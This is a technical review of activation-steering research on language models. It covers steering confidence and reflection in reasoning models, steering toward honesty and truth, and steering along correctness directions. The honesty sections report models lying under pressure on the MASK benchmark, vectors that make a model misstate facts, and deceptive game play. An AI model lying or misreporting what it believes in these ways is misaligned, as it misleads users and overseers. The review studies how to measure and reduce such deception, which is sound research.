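| Towards doubt | 136 (18%) | 73 (11%) |
| None | 121 (16%) | 58 (9%) |
| Towards confidence | 97 (13%) | 45 (7%) |

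Steering toward doubt led to 15 more corrections and 15 more losses, while steering toward confidence led to 24 fewer corrections and 13 fewer losses. Each difference is less than two standard errors, but corrections and losses both change in the order we would expect if confidence affects only whether the model reconsiders. If doubt helped the model find its mistakes, corrections should rise more than losses.

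The table also shows that reconsidering seldom works. The models could solve these questions but started from a wrong answer, and they ended with the same answer in 70 to 73% of continuations even when the researchers steered them towards doubt.

### Steering from the first token

A user can't know in advance where the proposals will appear, so Cheng and colleagues also steered continuously at α = 0.1, starting either at the first token or after 5,000 tokens. The table gives changes relative to no steering, averaged over the five benchmarks.

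| Model | Steering starts | Accuracy (points) | 95% interval | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | first token | −2.3 | −4.3 to −0.5 | −15.2% |
| Olmo | after 5,000 tokens | −0.7 | −2.1 to just above 0 | −7.1% |
| Qwen | first token | −0.4 | −2.2 to +1.5 | −8.4% |
| Qwen | after 5,000 tokens | +0.4 | −1.2 to +2.1 | −3.0% |
| Distill | first token | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.4 | −20.0% |
| Distill | after 5,000 tokens | −0.7 | −2.7 to +1.3 | −10.4% |

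Cheng and colleagues illustrate the loss of accuracy with Olmo's score on AIME, which fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, or from 97 to 91 correct runs out of 120 (30 problems with four runs each). If we treated all the runs as independent, the difference of 5 points would have a standard error of 5.3 points. The researchers' own interval, from −13.3 to +2.5 points, is somewhat narrower than that standard error would imply but still includes zero. They would need about 150 problems of this kind for an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 5 points.

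AIME also strongly affects the average, because its 30 problems count as much as the 200 in a larger set. Without AIME, Olmo's average loss would be about 1.6 points instead of 2.3. Still, Olmo's accuracy fell on all five benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

The clearest loss on a single benchmark was Distill's on OMEGA-500, with an interval from −7.8 to −2.1 points. The midpoint, about −5, is more than three standard errors from zero, which is too far to dismiss as chance even for the worst of 15 comparisons.

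Olmo's AIME traces give some indirect support to the researchers' suspicion that early confidence suppresses useful backtracking. Only 6 of the 113 finished traces without steering contained more than one distinct answer, so stopping at an earlier answer could have changed very few results. If the loss on AIME is real, most of it must come from steering before the model first proposed an answer, while it was still choosing a method or working through the steps.

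The benefit of waiting is less certain than it appears in the table. Olmo's loss was distinguishable from zero only with early steering, but the early and late losses differ by just 1.6 points, with a standard error of roughly 1. Waiting also reduces the amount of steering. Most GSM8K solutions and many MMLU-Pro solutions end well before 5,000 tokens, so with the delay they received no steering. An average over all five benchmarks can't separate the effect of steering later from the effect of steering less.

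The benchmarks with long traces make a fairer comparison. On OMEGA-500, early steering shortened Distill's traces by about 2,300 tokens and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Late steering shortened them by about 1,800 tokens and lowered accuracy by only about 1 point. On AIME, however, Distill's accuracy was 63.3% without steering, 60.8% with early steering and 58.3% with late steering. The difference between early and late steering could easily be noise in 120 runs. A direct test would steer only the first 5,000 tokens in one condition and an equal number of later tokens in another, and would record the first answer proposed in each trace.

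### Steering against reflection

Other researchers shorten reasoning by steering against reflection itself (checking and revising), without trying to change confidence. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Reflection Steering* that a reflection vector computed as the ordinary difference of means between reflective and non-reflective text also contains signals the model needs for reasoning. They estimated a direction common to all the reasoning states and removed the part of the reflection vector that lay along it. They say this removes only one source of overlap.

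Instead of adding a fixed vector, they shrink the part of the hidden state that lies along the reflection direction d, which has length 1:

h' = h − (1 − r)(d·h)d

Here r is the fraction of the hidden state's component along d that remains. For example, if d = (1, 0), r = 0.7 and h = (3, 1), the new hidden state is (2.1, 1). This scaling doesn't change a hidden state with no component along d, whereas adding a fixed vector moves every hidden state by the same amount.

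Across three Qwen-family models and two benchmarks, this reduced reasoning tokens by 16.9% on average. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it removed 21.8% of the tokens on MATH-500 and changed accuracy by −0.1 points. The researchers had used 150 of the 500 problems to make the vector. On the other 350, it removed 23.4% of the tokens and changed accuracy by +0.1 points. They chose r = 0.7 after seeing the results, so this study has the same kind of selection as Cheng and colleagues' study.

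However, Hu and colleagues ran an equivalence test on MATH-500, and the result supports a change in accuracy of less than 1 point in either direction. None of the six averages for confidence steering, whether from the first token or after a delay, would pass a test with that margin. The best current evidence that a model can reason less with almost no loss of accuracy therefore comes from steering a behaviour rather than confidence, on mathematics problems.

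They also measured how a small change at one layer affects later layers. In five traces, changes made at 43 of the 44 tested layers had grown by the last layer, and changes made at earlier layers tended to grow more. A push of α = 0.1 at every token may therefore have a larger effect than its size suggests.

Steering against reflection can also raise accuracy. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B this way. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.8% to 78.4%, while its average output shrank from 1,547 words to 1,008. The same steering vector raised the accuracy of two related models by 15.4 and 8.6 points.

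These runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens, an eighth of the limit in the study by Cheng and colleagues. A model that is still checking its work when it reaches the limit may never give its answer, so shorter reasoning can raise accuracy even if the steps are no better. Prompting the model to reflect less was enough to raise accuracy to 67.2%. Repeating the experiment with a much higher limit, which would give the unsteered model room to finish, would show how much of the gain came from finishing in time.

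Zhuang and colleagues also found that whether a model reflects at a given point is largely a matter of chance. They took 541 places where words such as "wait" or "verify" seemed to mark reflection and reran the model ten times from each. At 93.3% of them, reflection did not reliably recur. A steering vector made from single traces therefore includes many places where the model had no strong tendency to reflect. Using only the places where reflection reliably recurred accounted for most of their improvement over an earlier method. The finding also supports Cheng and colleagues' decision to measure the probability of backtracking instead of just noting whether it occurred.

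### After the model has settled on an answer

Cheng and colleagues began most of their tests after the model had reached a candidate answer. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) studied how the effect of steering changes as a model approaches its answer. They steered Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, towards a particular answer rather than a level of confidence.

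In one problem, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss if the book sells for 25.75 instead. The book cost 25, so the correct answer is a 3% profit. The model calculated the cost correctly but then wrote that it would "calculate the loss" and answered "3% loss".

The researchers first measured how uncertain the final answer was at each token by restarting the model from there many times, with different next tokens, and recording the final answers. For steering, they used the difference of means between 500 solutions that ended in the desired answer and 500 that ended in another. They then restarted the original solution from each token, steered every token after it, and compared how often the desired answer appeared with and without steering.

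Steering towards "3% profit" worked relatively well until the word "loss", the 114th token, where its success dropped to nearly zero. The restarts without steering also switched to "3% loss" at that token. Across token positions, the success of steering correlated with the probability of the desired answer without steering, with a coefficient of 0.57 on logarithmic scales.

The steering analysis covers only four problems, chosen because the model was uncertain about them, and the correlation comes from one of them. Neighbouring tokens share most of their preceding text, so measurements at different tokens in one solution are far from independent. A correlation of 0.57 also leaves about two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Still, the sudden drop in the book problem is hard to attribute to noise because it persists for the rest of the solution.

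Some later work suggests the pattern is more general. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) also restarts models after each reasoning step, and reports that they are often uncertain at first and settle on a course of action while they reason. Models can commit much earlier when the decision is simple. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a probe applied before the model had written any reasoning could predict with over 90% accuracy whether it would call an external tool. Steering that early signal sometimes changed the decision and usually made the reasoning longer. Confidence steering from the same position has the opposite effect on length, so length alone is a poor guide to how sure a model is.

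The vector used by Zur and colleagues pointed towards an answer that the researchers had specified, so it could correct a mistake only because someone already knew the solution. Their results therefore don't show that confidence improves reasoning, but they do help explain why timing mattered in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues. Once a model has settled on an answer, steering can shorten or prolong its checking, usually without changing the answer, so late steering would do little to lower or raise accuracy.

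Steering has more influence early in a trace, while the answer is still open. Increasing confidence could in principle help then, but none of the three models gained accuracy on average when steering began at the first token. Cheng and colleagues tested only one strength of steering from that point, and only towards confidence. They did not test a small push towards doubt during the first few thousand tokens, while a model is still choosing its method. *U-Space* (2026) shows that such a local push is possible. In one example, steering towards ambiguity during the reasoning lowered the model's confidence in the targeted passage.

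## Steering honesty and truthfulness

Steering confidence changed how long models reasoned and how often they answered, but it seldom changed how well they solved problems. Researchers have also steered models towards honesty and truthfulness, and some of this steering clearly raised scores on question-answering tests. Whether the higher scores mean the models got better at finding right answers depends on what the tests measure.

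### Saying, believing and being right

A model is honest if it says what it believes, even when the belief is false. Its truth beliefs are its judgements about which statements are true, and it is accurate if those judgements are right. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) also calls a model "truthful" if its statements are true, whatever it believes.

Suppose that a model has to multiply 17 by 24. The right answer is 408.

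| Result the model reaches | Answer it gives | Honest? | Right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 408 | 408 | yes | yes |
| 408 | 398 | no | no |
| 398 | 398 | yes | no |
| 398 | 408 | no | yes |

A model that makes an arithmetic slip, reaches 398 and reports 398 gives an honest answer that is wrong. Steering it towards honesty can't help, because it already reports what it found. Honesty would help a model that reaches 408 and reports something else. If steering made a model perfectly honest and changed nothing else, its accuracy would change by

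P(belief right, answer wrong) − P(belief wrong, answer right)

On an ordinary mathematics problem, little draws a model's answer away from its belief, so both terms should be close to zero. The first term can be large when something does, such as an instruction to deceive or a popular myth. Most tests of honesty steering use such situations.

### Shifting selected attention heads

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, towards true answers on TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

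They shifted the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole hidden state. A layer's attention mechanism consists of many heads, which gather information from earlier tokens separately and add their results to the residual stream. LLaMA-7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. The method has five steps:

1. Pair each question with its true and false reference answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs, and record every head's output at the last token of each pair.
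2. Train a linear probe on each head to separate true pairs from false ones, and test it on a fifth of the pairs. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%.
3. Select the heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each selected head, find the direction θ from the average output for false pairs to the average for true pairs, and the standard deviation σ of the outputs along it.
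5. Add α·σ·θ to the head's output at every token while the model writes its answer.

For LLaMA-7B, Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and an α of 15 or 20, depending on how they split the questions between fitting and testing. The table shows results from fitting the vectors on half the questions and testing on the other half. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA-7B that other groups trained to follow instructions. A judge model labelled each written answer as true or false and as informative or not. Li and colleagues report the share of true answers and the product of that share and the share of informative answers, so dividing the product by the true share gives the informative share.

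| Model | True answers | Informative answers | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 45.1% | 97% → 94% | 25.7% → 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 27.8% → 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 33.3% → 38.9% |

Steering in a random direction raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers by only 0.7 points, so the effect depends on the direction. Prompting worked better than steering when each method used only 5% of the questions. Steering raised the product of the two shares from 30.5% to 43.5%, while putting sample questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%. Combining the methods raised it to 51.4%.

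### What a TruthfulQA gain measures

A model could give more true answers by remembering more facts, avoiding common misconceptions or hedging. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model that always gave this reply would get a perfect score for truth. The share of answers that are informative shows how much of the gain came from such replies.

If every uninformative answer counts as true, the share of answers that are both true and informative is the share that are true minus the share that are uninformative. For Vicuna, this rose from 48.2% to 72.1%, a gain of 23.9 points. The other 9.1 points of its 33-point gain in true answers, or 28%, came from hedging. By the same calculation, hedging accounted for 20% of LLaMA-7B's gain and 5% of Alpaca's. In the run that used only 5% of the questions, it accounted for about 45% of LLaMA-7B's gain. Some hedging is desirable, since "I have no comment"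 is the reference answer to some questions.

Most of the gain is therefore in informative true answers, at least in the main runs. In the multiple-choice version of the test, a model is correct if it assigns a true answer a higher probability than the false ones. Steering raised accuracy on this version by 3 to 6 points, compared with 14 to 34 points for written answers, so better recall seems to explain little of the gain.

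Li and colleagues also applied the vectors from TruthfulQA to three other tests without adjusting them:

| Test | LLaMA-7B | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6% | 51.3% |
| TriviaQA | 89.6% | 91.1% |
| MMLU | 35.7% | 40.2% |

Natural Questions contains real Google search queries. For this test and TriviaQA, the researchers had GPT-4 write a plausible false answer to each question and checked whether LLaMA-7B gave the true answer a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and the unsteered model scored just under that on Natural Questions, so it favored the false answer slightly more often than the true one. Steering mostly removed that bias. This again looks like resistance to plausible errors, because the model never had to produce an answer.

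The gain on MMLU is better evidence that steering can raise accuracy more widely, since its questions cover 57 subjects and don't target misconceptions. Li and colleagues think the gain probably came in part from the resemblance between its questions and those in TruthfulQA. LLaMA-7B was also a weak model with no instruction training, and 35.7% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A vector made from question-and-answer pairs might have helped the model handle the format. The overall MMLU score can't show whether the model also got better at questions that require several steps.

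The researchers claim more broadly that LLaMA-7B "knows" more than it tells, because its probes were 40 points more accurate than its own answers, but this comparison exaggerates the gap. A probe only has to classify an answer that someone else has written, which is a different and easier task than writing a true answer from scratch. About 56% of the reference answers are false, so a probe that called every answer false would score about 56%.

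### Vectors from honest and dishonest prompts

Zou and colleagues gave a model the same true statements under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest, and took the main direction of the differences between the two sets of hidden states as an honesty vector. Adding the vector made the model tell the truth in examples where the prompt told it to lie. In another example, a model correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain, but said the highest mountain was in the United States when the vector was subtracted. Steering can therefore make answers less accurate by making the model misreport a fact it can still recall.

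They also tried to raise multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA in four ways, using the prompts "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". A variant of an earlier method, ActAdd, raised accuracy by just under 3 points in both models tested. ActAdd adds the difference between the hidden states at the last token of each prompt. The table covers the other three methods. The reading vector is a fixed direction computed from general instructions, like the steering vectors in earlier sections. The contrast vector is the difference between the model's hidden states under the two prompts, recomputed for each question, which requires more than three times the computation. LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation) trains small additions to the model's weights that move its hidden states in the truthful direction, so no vector has to be added at run time.

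| Llama 2 Chat model | No steering | Reading vector | Contrast vector | LoRRA | Model rates each answer, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 34.1% | 47.9% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 42.4% | 54.0% | 47.5% | 50.3% |

The standard score depends on which answer is the most probable continuation of the question. For the last column, the researchers asked the model to rate how truthful each answer was and chose the highest-rated one. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this alone raised the score by 14.4 points, compared with 18.1 for the contrast vector. Asking the model was therefore enough to get most of the information needed for the higher score. In the smaller model, asking added only 1.2 points, much less than steering did.

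Zou and colleagues interpret the low standard scores as dishonesty, because the models often selected answers that conflicted with their internal representation of truth. "Dishonesty" is a strong word, since the models may only be imitating what people write. A myth can be the most probable continuation of a question because people repeat it often, without any intent to mislead.

They do report one gain outside TruthfulQA. As they trained the 13-billion-parameter model for honesty with LoRRA, its average accuracy also rose on three sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about school science. This suggests the model got somewhat better at choosing true answers over false ones, but the gain came from training the weights, and the questions are short.

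### Changing what a model judges to be true

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) steered truth beliefs more directly. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 models simple statements, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and asked for a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. They first found which hidden states influenced the verdict by copying states from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement. They then steered one influential group of states, located over the end of the statement, including the full stop, well before the model had to give its verdict.

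They measured the effect with the average difference D between the probability of TRUE and the probability of FALSE. For a push that should make false statements look true, the normalised effect is

(D_false, steered − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means steering did nothing, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. Suppose D is −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones. If steering raises D for the false statements to +0.56, the effect is 1.36/1.6 = 0.85.

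The researchers fitted vectors on statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They also tried a vector made from the difference between likely and unlikely endings to nonfactual text.

| Vector | 13B: false judged true | 13B: true judged false | 70B: false judged true | 70B: true judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
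| Cities, probe weights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The vector transferred from cities to Spanish vocabulary, so it isn't tied to one topic. Steering with it also changed the model's own answers, not just a probe's reading. But the vector for likely text had a large effect too, although it contained no information about truth. Truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements, so part of the effect may come from how expected a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements can't separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

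None of this steering makes the model more accurate. Steering towards "true" improves its verdicts on true statements and worsens them on false ones. If it worked fully, the model would call every statement true and score about 50% on an even mix. Marks and Tegmark say they are studying the truth of statements, not whether models answer questions correctly. They measured only the next token, so their results don't show whether the model reasons from the altered belief. One test would be to steer it towards accepting that Chicago is in Canada, then ask which currency people use there. If it reasons from that belief, it should answer Canadian dollars.

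The choice of steering vector can also change how well steering works. In the 13-billion-parameter model, probe weights classified the Spanish statements about as well as the difference of means, but steering with them had less than half the effect in one direction and little more than half in the other. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern in LLaMA-7B, where probe weights raised the share of true answers to 36.3%, compared with 45.1% for the difference of means. This adds to the doubt about the solvability experiment, in which Sanyal and colleagues steered with probe weights. In the 70-billion-parameter model, however, the two types of vector worked about equally well for making true statements look false.

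*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of where truth directions come from. In text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict later words better if it tracks whether earlier statements were true. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. If large models learn truth directions in the same way, pushing a model along one may make it continue as a reliable text would. That could help it avoid repeating a myth, but it wouldn't supply a fact the model had never learned or correct a faulty calculation.

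### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that most tests described as measuring honesty actually measure accuracy. In MASK, the model answers the same factual question under two conditions. A pressure prompt gives it a reason to state something false, while repeated neutral prompts establish what it believes. One example is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

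Here, a model's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently to neutral prompts, not a reading from its hidden states. The model lies when its statement under pressure differs from its belief, and it is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie).

Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This suggests that honesty and accuracy are different properties.

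Ren and colleagues tested LoRRA and an instruction to be honest on two Llama 2 models. LoRRA raised the honesty score by 6.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1 points in the 13-billion-parameter model. The instruction raised it by 12.2 and 8.8 points, respectively. Their comparison covers only honesty and leaves out the benchmark's accuracy scores before and after each intervention, which could have shown whether LoRRA changed the models' beliefs as well as their willingness to state them.

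The honesty score can also reward evasion, because a model that avoids the question doesn't count as lying. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, for an honesty score of 73.4%. But no model in the main comparison gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46% of cases, so in at least 27% of cases Claude either avoided a clear statement or had no consistent belief. An intervention could raise the score by increasing the share of such cases, just as hedging raises the share of true answers on TruthfulQA.

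Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, got larger gains in a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B. They fitted an honesty direction on 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as overlooking a security flaw in code, and the affected user asked about it. They used the system prompt to instruct the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

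Two of their methods steer only the tokens whose hidden states look dishonest to a probe. Let v be the honesty direction with length 1, ρ = v·h the position of the hidden state along it, and m the boundary between dishonest and honest. The mirror method applies

h' = h + 2α(m − ρ)v, if ρ < m

With α = 1, a token 1 unit on the dishonest side of the boundary moves to 1 unit on the honest side. The researchers used α = 4 in their main tests, which moves the same token to 7 units on the honest side. Their other selective method moves every dishonest token to the same target, which they set 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest replies. That standard deviation comes from averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens, but the target is still far beyond an ordinary honest state.

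On MASK, steering raised the honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed target and to 75.5% with the mirror method. Steering also raised honesty when the dishonesty came from the model's weights. Training another copy of the model on risky financial advice lowered its score to 46.2%, and the same vector raised it to 79.4% with the fixed target and 74.6% with the mirror method.

On their own test scenarios, the effect depended heavily on which tokens they steered. When the prompt told the model to deflect, a judge model gave its unsteered replies an average honesty score of 24 out of 100. Steering every token, including the prompt, raised this to between 62 and 77, depending on the method. Steering only the reply raised it to about 40. Part of the effect may therefore come from changing how the model processes the instruction to deflect, rather than how honest it is while writing.

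The side effects of steering are not evidence of better reasoning. Herbster and colleagues measured performance on MMLU and two tests of conversational ability, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. Adding a fixed honesty vector to every token lowered scores on all three, while the mirror method preserved them best. The fixed-target method also lowered Llama's scores because it steered text that had nothing to do with honesty. The hidden states for this neutral text often fell on the dishonest side of the boundary.

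Steering a model towards honesty can also make it worse at its task. In a version of the game Among Us, where impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering the impostors towards honesty with the fixed-target method cut their win rate from 51% to 5%. They may have planned as well as before and lost because they were less deceptive.

### Little evidence on mathematics

It is hard to find studies that steer newer models towards honesty or truth and also report a separate mathematics score. *REAL* (2025) steers models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but applies the steering to truthful answers, knowledge questions and general behaviour.

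*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering led Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B to give more answers that were both true and informative, while their scores on a general set of short benchmarks stayed close to those without steering. According to the paper, the TruthfulQA experiment used 81 questions, some to make the steering vector and the rest to test it. If half were used for testing, a share of true and informative answers near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so only a large gain could be distinguished from chance.

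The best controls come from *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which uses a direction fitted to correct and incorrect answers. On 617 held-out questions, moving from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive steering changed the result by 9.1 percentage points. The change was −0.8 points for a random direction and −0.3 for a direction perpendicular to the learned one. The effect is therefore specific to the learned direction, but the 9.1 points include any harm from negative steering, so the improvement over no steering could be much smaller.

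Sadeghi and Becker measure truth steering in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by how much it changes the answer margin, on a logarithmic scale. An increase of 1 multiplies the relative odds of the favoured answer by about 2.7. The chosen answer changes only if the margin crosses zero, so a steering vector can clearly change the margin but correct few mistakes.

An experiment based on the multiplication example could fill the gap. Researchers could give a model mathematics problems under two system prompts, one ordinary and one that tells it to report wrong answers, and apply the same honesty vector under both. If the vector affects only honesty, it should restore the accuracy lost under the deceptive prompt and leave accuracy under the ordinary prompt unchanged. If accuracy rises under the ordinary prompt, while reasoning length stays the same and a random vector produces no such gain, that would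 be evidence that honesty steering also improves the calculation.

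## Steering directions learned from right and wrong answers

Researchers can also steer a model towards correctness directly, rather than towards confidence or honesty. They average the model's activations over its right and wrong attempts at a set of problems, subtract the wrong-attempt average from the right-attempt average, and scale the result to length 1. They then steer with this vector while the model works on new problems.

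This vector doesn't necessarily represent a belief. The model may have been more confident in its right answers, but right and wrong attempts can also differ in length, wording or the difficulty of the question. Steering with the vector would be useful whatever it represented if it raised accuracy, but in the most thorough test so far, it did not raise accuracy. Vectors made in other ways have raised mathematics scores, so we can compare the successful and unsuccessful methods.

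### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer 10,178 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, ten times each. Liu calls a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the question right in at least six of the ten attempts and the wrong attempt was longer than 200 tokens. Over 99% of wrong attempts were that long, so in practice the label means a wrong answer to a question the model usually gets right. The label doesn't show that the length of the reasoning caused the mistake. About 31% of the wrong answers got this label. Most of the others contained false medical facts or faulty logic.

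These failures are a better target for steering than the problems in Sanyal and colleagues' study, which the models almost never solved. When Liu took the most common of ten answers to each test question, accuracy rose by 7.4 points to 72.7%. At least one of the ten answers was right on 94.2% of the questions, so the model was able to do better, which left room for steering to help.

A linear probe on the last token of the finished response separated overthinking from the other failures with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "not overthinking" would score 66.7%. The probe correctly classified 90% of the other failures but only 34% of the overthinking ones, so its balanced accuracy (the average of the two) was 62.3%. Liu's abstract wrongly gives 71.6% as the balanced accuracy. A second probe, which separated overthinking from right answers, reached 81.5%.

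Both probes read the hidden state after the model had answered. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, balanced accuracy for overthinking was only 54.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the signal therefore appears while the model is writing.

### No gain from 29 set-ups

Liu tried 29 ways of adding vectors, most of them on 1,273 new questions. Some used a difference of means for one type of failure, and others used the part common to all three types. Liu also tried probe weights, vectors from the end of the prompt, combinations of up to five directions, and steering at several layers. At α = 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as a typical hidden state. The table shows some of the results.

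| Steering vector | α | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for the type of failure | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Difference of means for the type of failure | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| The same type of vector, from the end of the prompt | 1.5 | +1.6 |
| Weights of the probe for right answers and overthinking | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Weights of the probe for right answers and overthinking | 3.0 | −3.8 |
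| Difference of means common to all failures | 1.5 | −12.1 |

Seven of Liu's 29 set-ups lowered accuracy significantly, by 3.0 to 12.1 points, although the abstract describes all 29 results as close to zero. The other 22 changed accuracy by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, and none of the gains was distinguishable from zero.

The first result in the table has a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4 points, which rules out a gain as large as the one from taking the most common answer, but not a gain of 2 points. Liu argues that if steering raised accuracy by 2.5 points, the chance of so many results near zero would be less than one in 10¹⁵. The calculation assumes that the 29 results are independent, but they come from the same questions and closely related vectors.

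In the first set-up, steering corrected 32.0% of the wrong answers and made 17.4% of the right ones wrong. The model was right on 65.1% of the questions without steering, so each kind of change affected about 11% of all questions, and the two cancelled out. Some of these changes would have happened without steering, because unsteered accuracy varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run.

Liu found no gain in Qwen2.5-7B either, where accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.8 points across nine set-ups. On 300 science questions, steering Llama with the vector for the type of failure left accuracy unchanged, while the common vector lowered it by 7.0 points. The science result is imprecise, because the 95% interval would extend more than 5 points either way if steering changed as many answers as it did on the medical questions.

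A mismatch in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, probably doesn't explain the lack of a gain. Liu made the vectors from attempts at a temperature of 0.8 but steered at 0.1, and the directions at the two temperatures had a cosine similarity of only about 0.41. But when Liu steered at 0.8 on 300 questions, accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

### A control with refusals

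Liu also checked that the steering code worked by testing it on refusal, a behaviour that researchers already know how to steer. Liu computed a refusal vector as the difference in mean activations between 20 harmful prompts, which the model refused, and 20 harmless ones, then used it to steer the model on 50 borderline prompts.

Without steering, the model refused four of the prompts. The strongest steering towards refusal raised this to nine, while steering towards compliance left it between three and five. On seven prompts, the model refused more often when steered towards refusal than when steered towards compliance, and the reverse happened on none. If the direction of steering made no difference, the probability that all seven would differ in the expected way would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.008.

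This shows that the code can steer the model in a chosen direction. It doesn't show that the medical vectors were strong enough or applied at the right layers, because Liu steered refusals at layers 26 to 28 with α between 2 and 6, but steered medical answers mostly around layer 16 with α up to 3. The 12.1-point loss is better evidence that steering at layer 16 affects the model's answers.

As a second check, Liu tested truthfulness vectors on 417 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 3.1 points, but none of the gains was statistically significant. Shifting attention heads in LLaMA-7B also raised accuracy by 3.1 points on the same kind of test, so a sample of this size could easily miss a real effect of truthfulness steering.

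### Whether the failure signal overlaps with reasoning

Liu's explanation is entanglement. The direction that marks a failure may overlap with directions the model needs to work out the answer, so any push along it disturbs the reasoning too. To measure the overlap, Liu defines a specificity ratio for each failure vector v:

s = ‖v − v_shared‖²/‖v‖² = 1 − cos²(v, v̄)

Here v̄ is the average of the vectors for the three types of failure, and v_shared is the part of v that lies along v̄. The ratio is 0 when v points the same way as v̄ and 1 when v is perpendicular to v̄. Liu reports ratios of 0.119 for overthinking and 0.999 for refusal, and concludes that 88% of the overthinking vector is shared with computation that the task requires.

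The ratio doesn't measure that. It compares the overthinking vector with the other failure vectors, and all three are differences between right and wrong answers, so we would expect them to be similar. If three vectors of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of c with one another, their average specificity is

s = 2(1 − c)/3

The average similarity in Llama was 0.82, which gives a specificity ratio of 0.12. The ratio therefore provides no information beyond the similarity of the three vectors. Each vector is also part of the average it is compared with, so even three perpendicular vectors would have ratios of only 0.67. The refusal vector was not part of the average, so its ratio could be close to 1. When Liu included it in the average, its ratio fell to 0.851 and the ratio for overthinking rose to 0.335, which made the gap much smaller.

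Liu also compared two kinds of wrong answers. Overthinking failures are wrong answers to questions the model usually gets right, while failures with false facts come from missing knowledge. Liu subtracted the average hidden state for the second kind from the average for the first. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the correctness direction, although it involved no right answers. On average, overthinking failures therefore score higher along the correctness direction than failures with false facts. The direction may partly track how familiar the material is to the model, and steering along it wouldn't supply missing knowledge or repair a faulty argument.

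The large loss from the common vector is more direct evidence of entanglement, but it is puzzling because that vector is so similar to the one for the type of failure. A ratio of 0.119 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.94, or an angle of about 20 degrees. With the same α, the vector for the type of failure changed accuracy by −0.2 points and the common vector changed it by −12.1. Liu pooled all layers to compute the ratio, so the angle at the steered layer may be larger. The method that used the vector for the type of failure also had to detect that type before choosing a vector. It isn't clear that either difference explains a gap of 12 points.

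The loss also didn't recur in Qwen, where the common vector raised accuracy by 0.5 and 0.8 points at two strengths. Qwen may have received a weaker push relative to the length of its hidden states, but Liu reports that ratio only for Llama. If the pushes were comparable, the harm is specific to one model.

### Erasing the direction

Concept erasure is the scaling that Hu and colleagues used against reflection, taken all the way, so that nothing along the direction d remains:

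h' = h − (d·h)d

If the failure signal were separate from the reasoning, the model should do about as well without it.

When Liu erased the overthinking direction at layer 16, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. The erasure changed 131 answers from wrong to right and 177 from right to wrong, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. The abstract calls the method LEACE, after a more elaborate technique, but Liu notes that it is the simple projection above. A variant that adjusts for the spread of the hidden states lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

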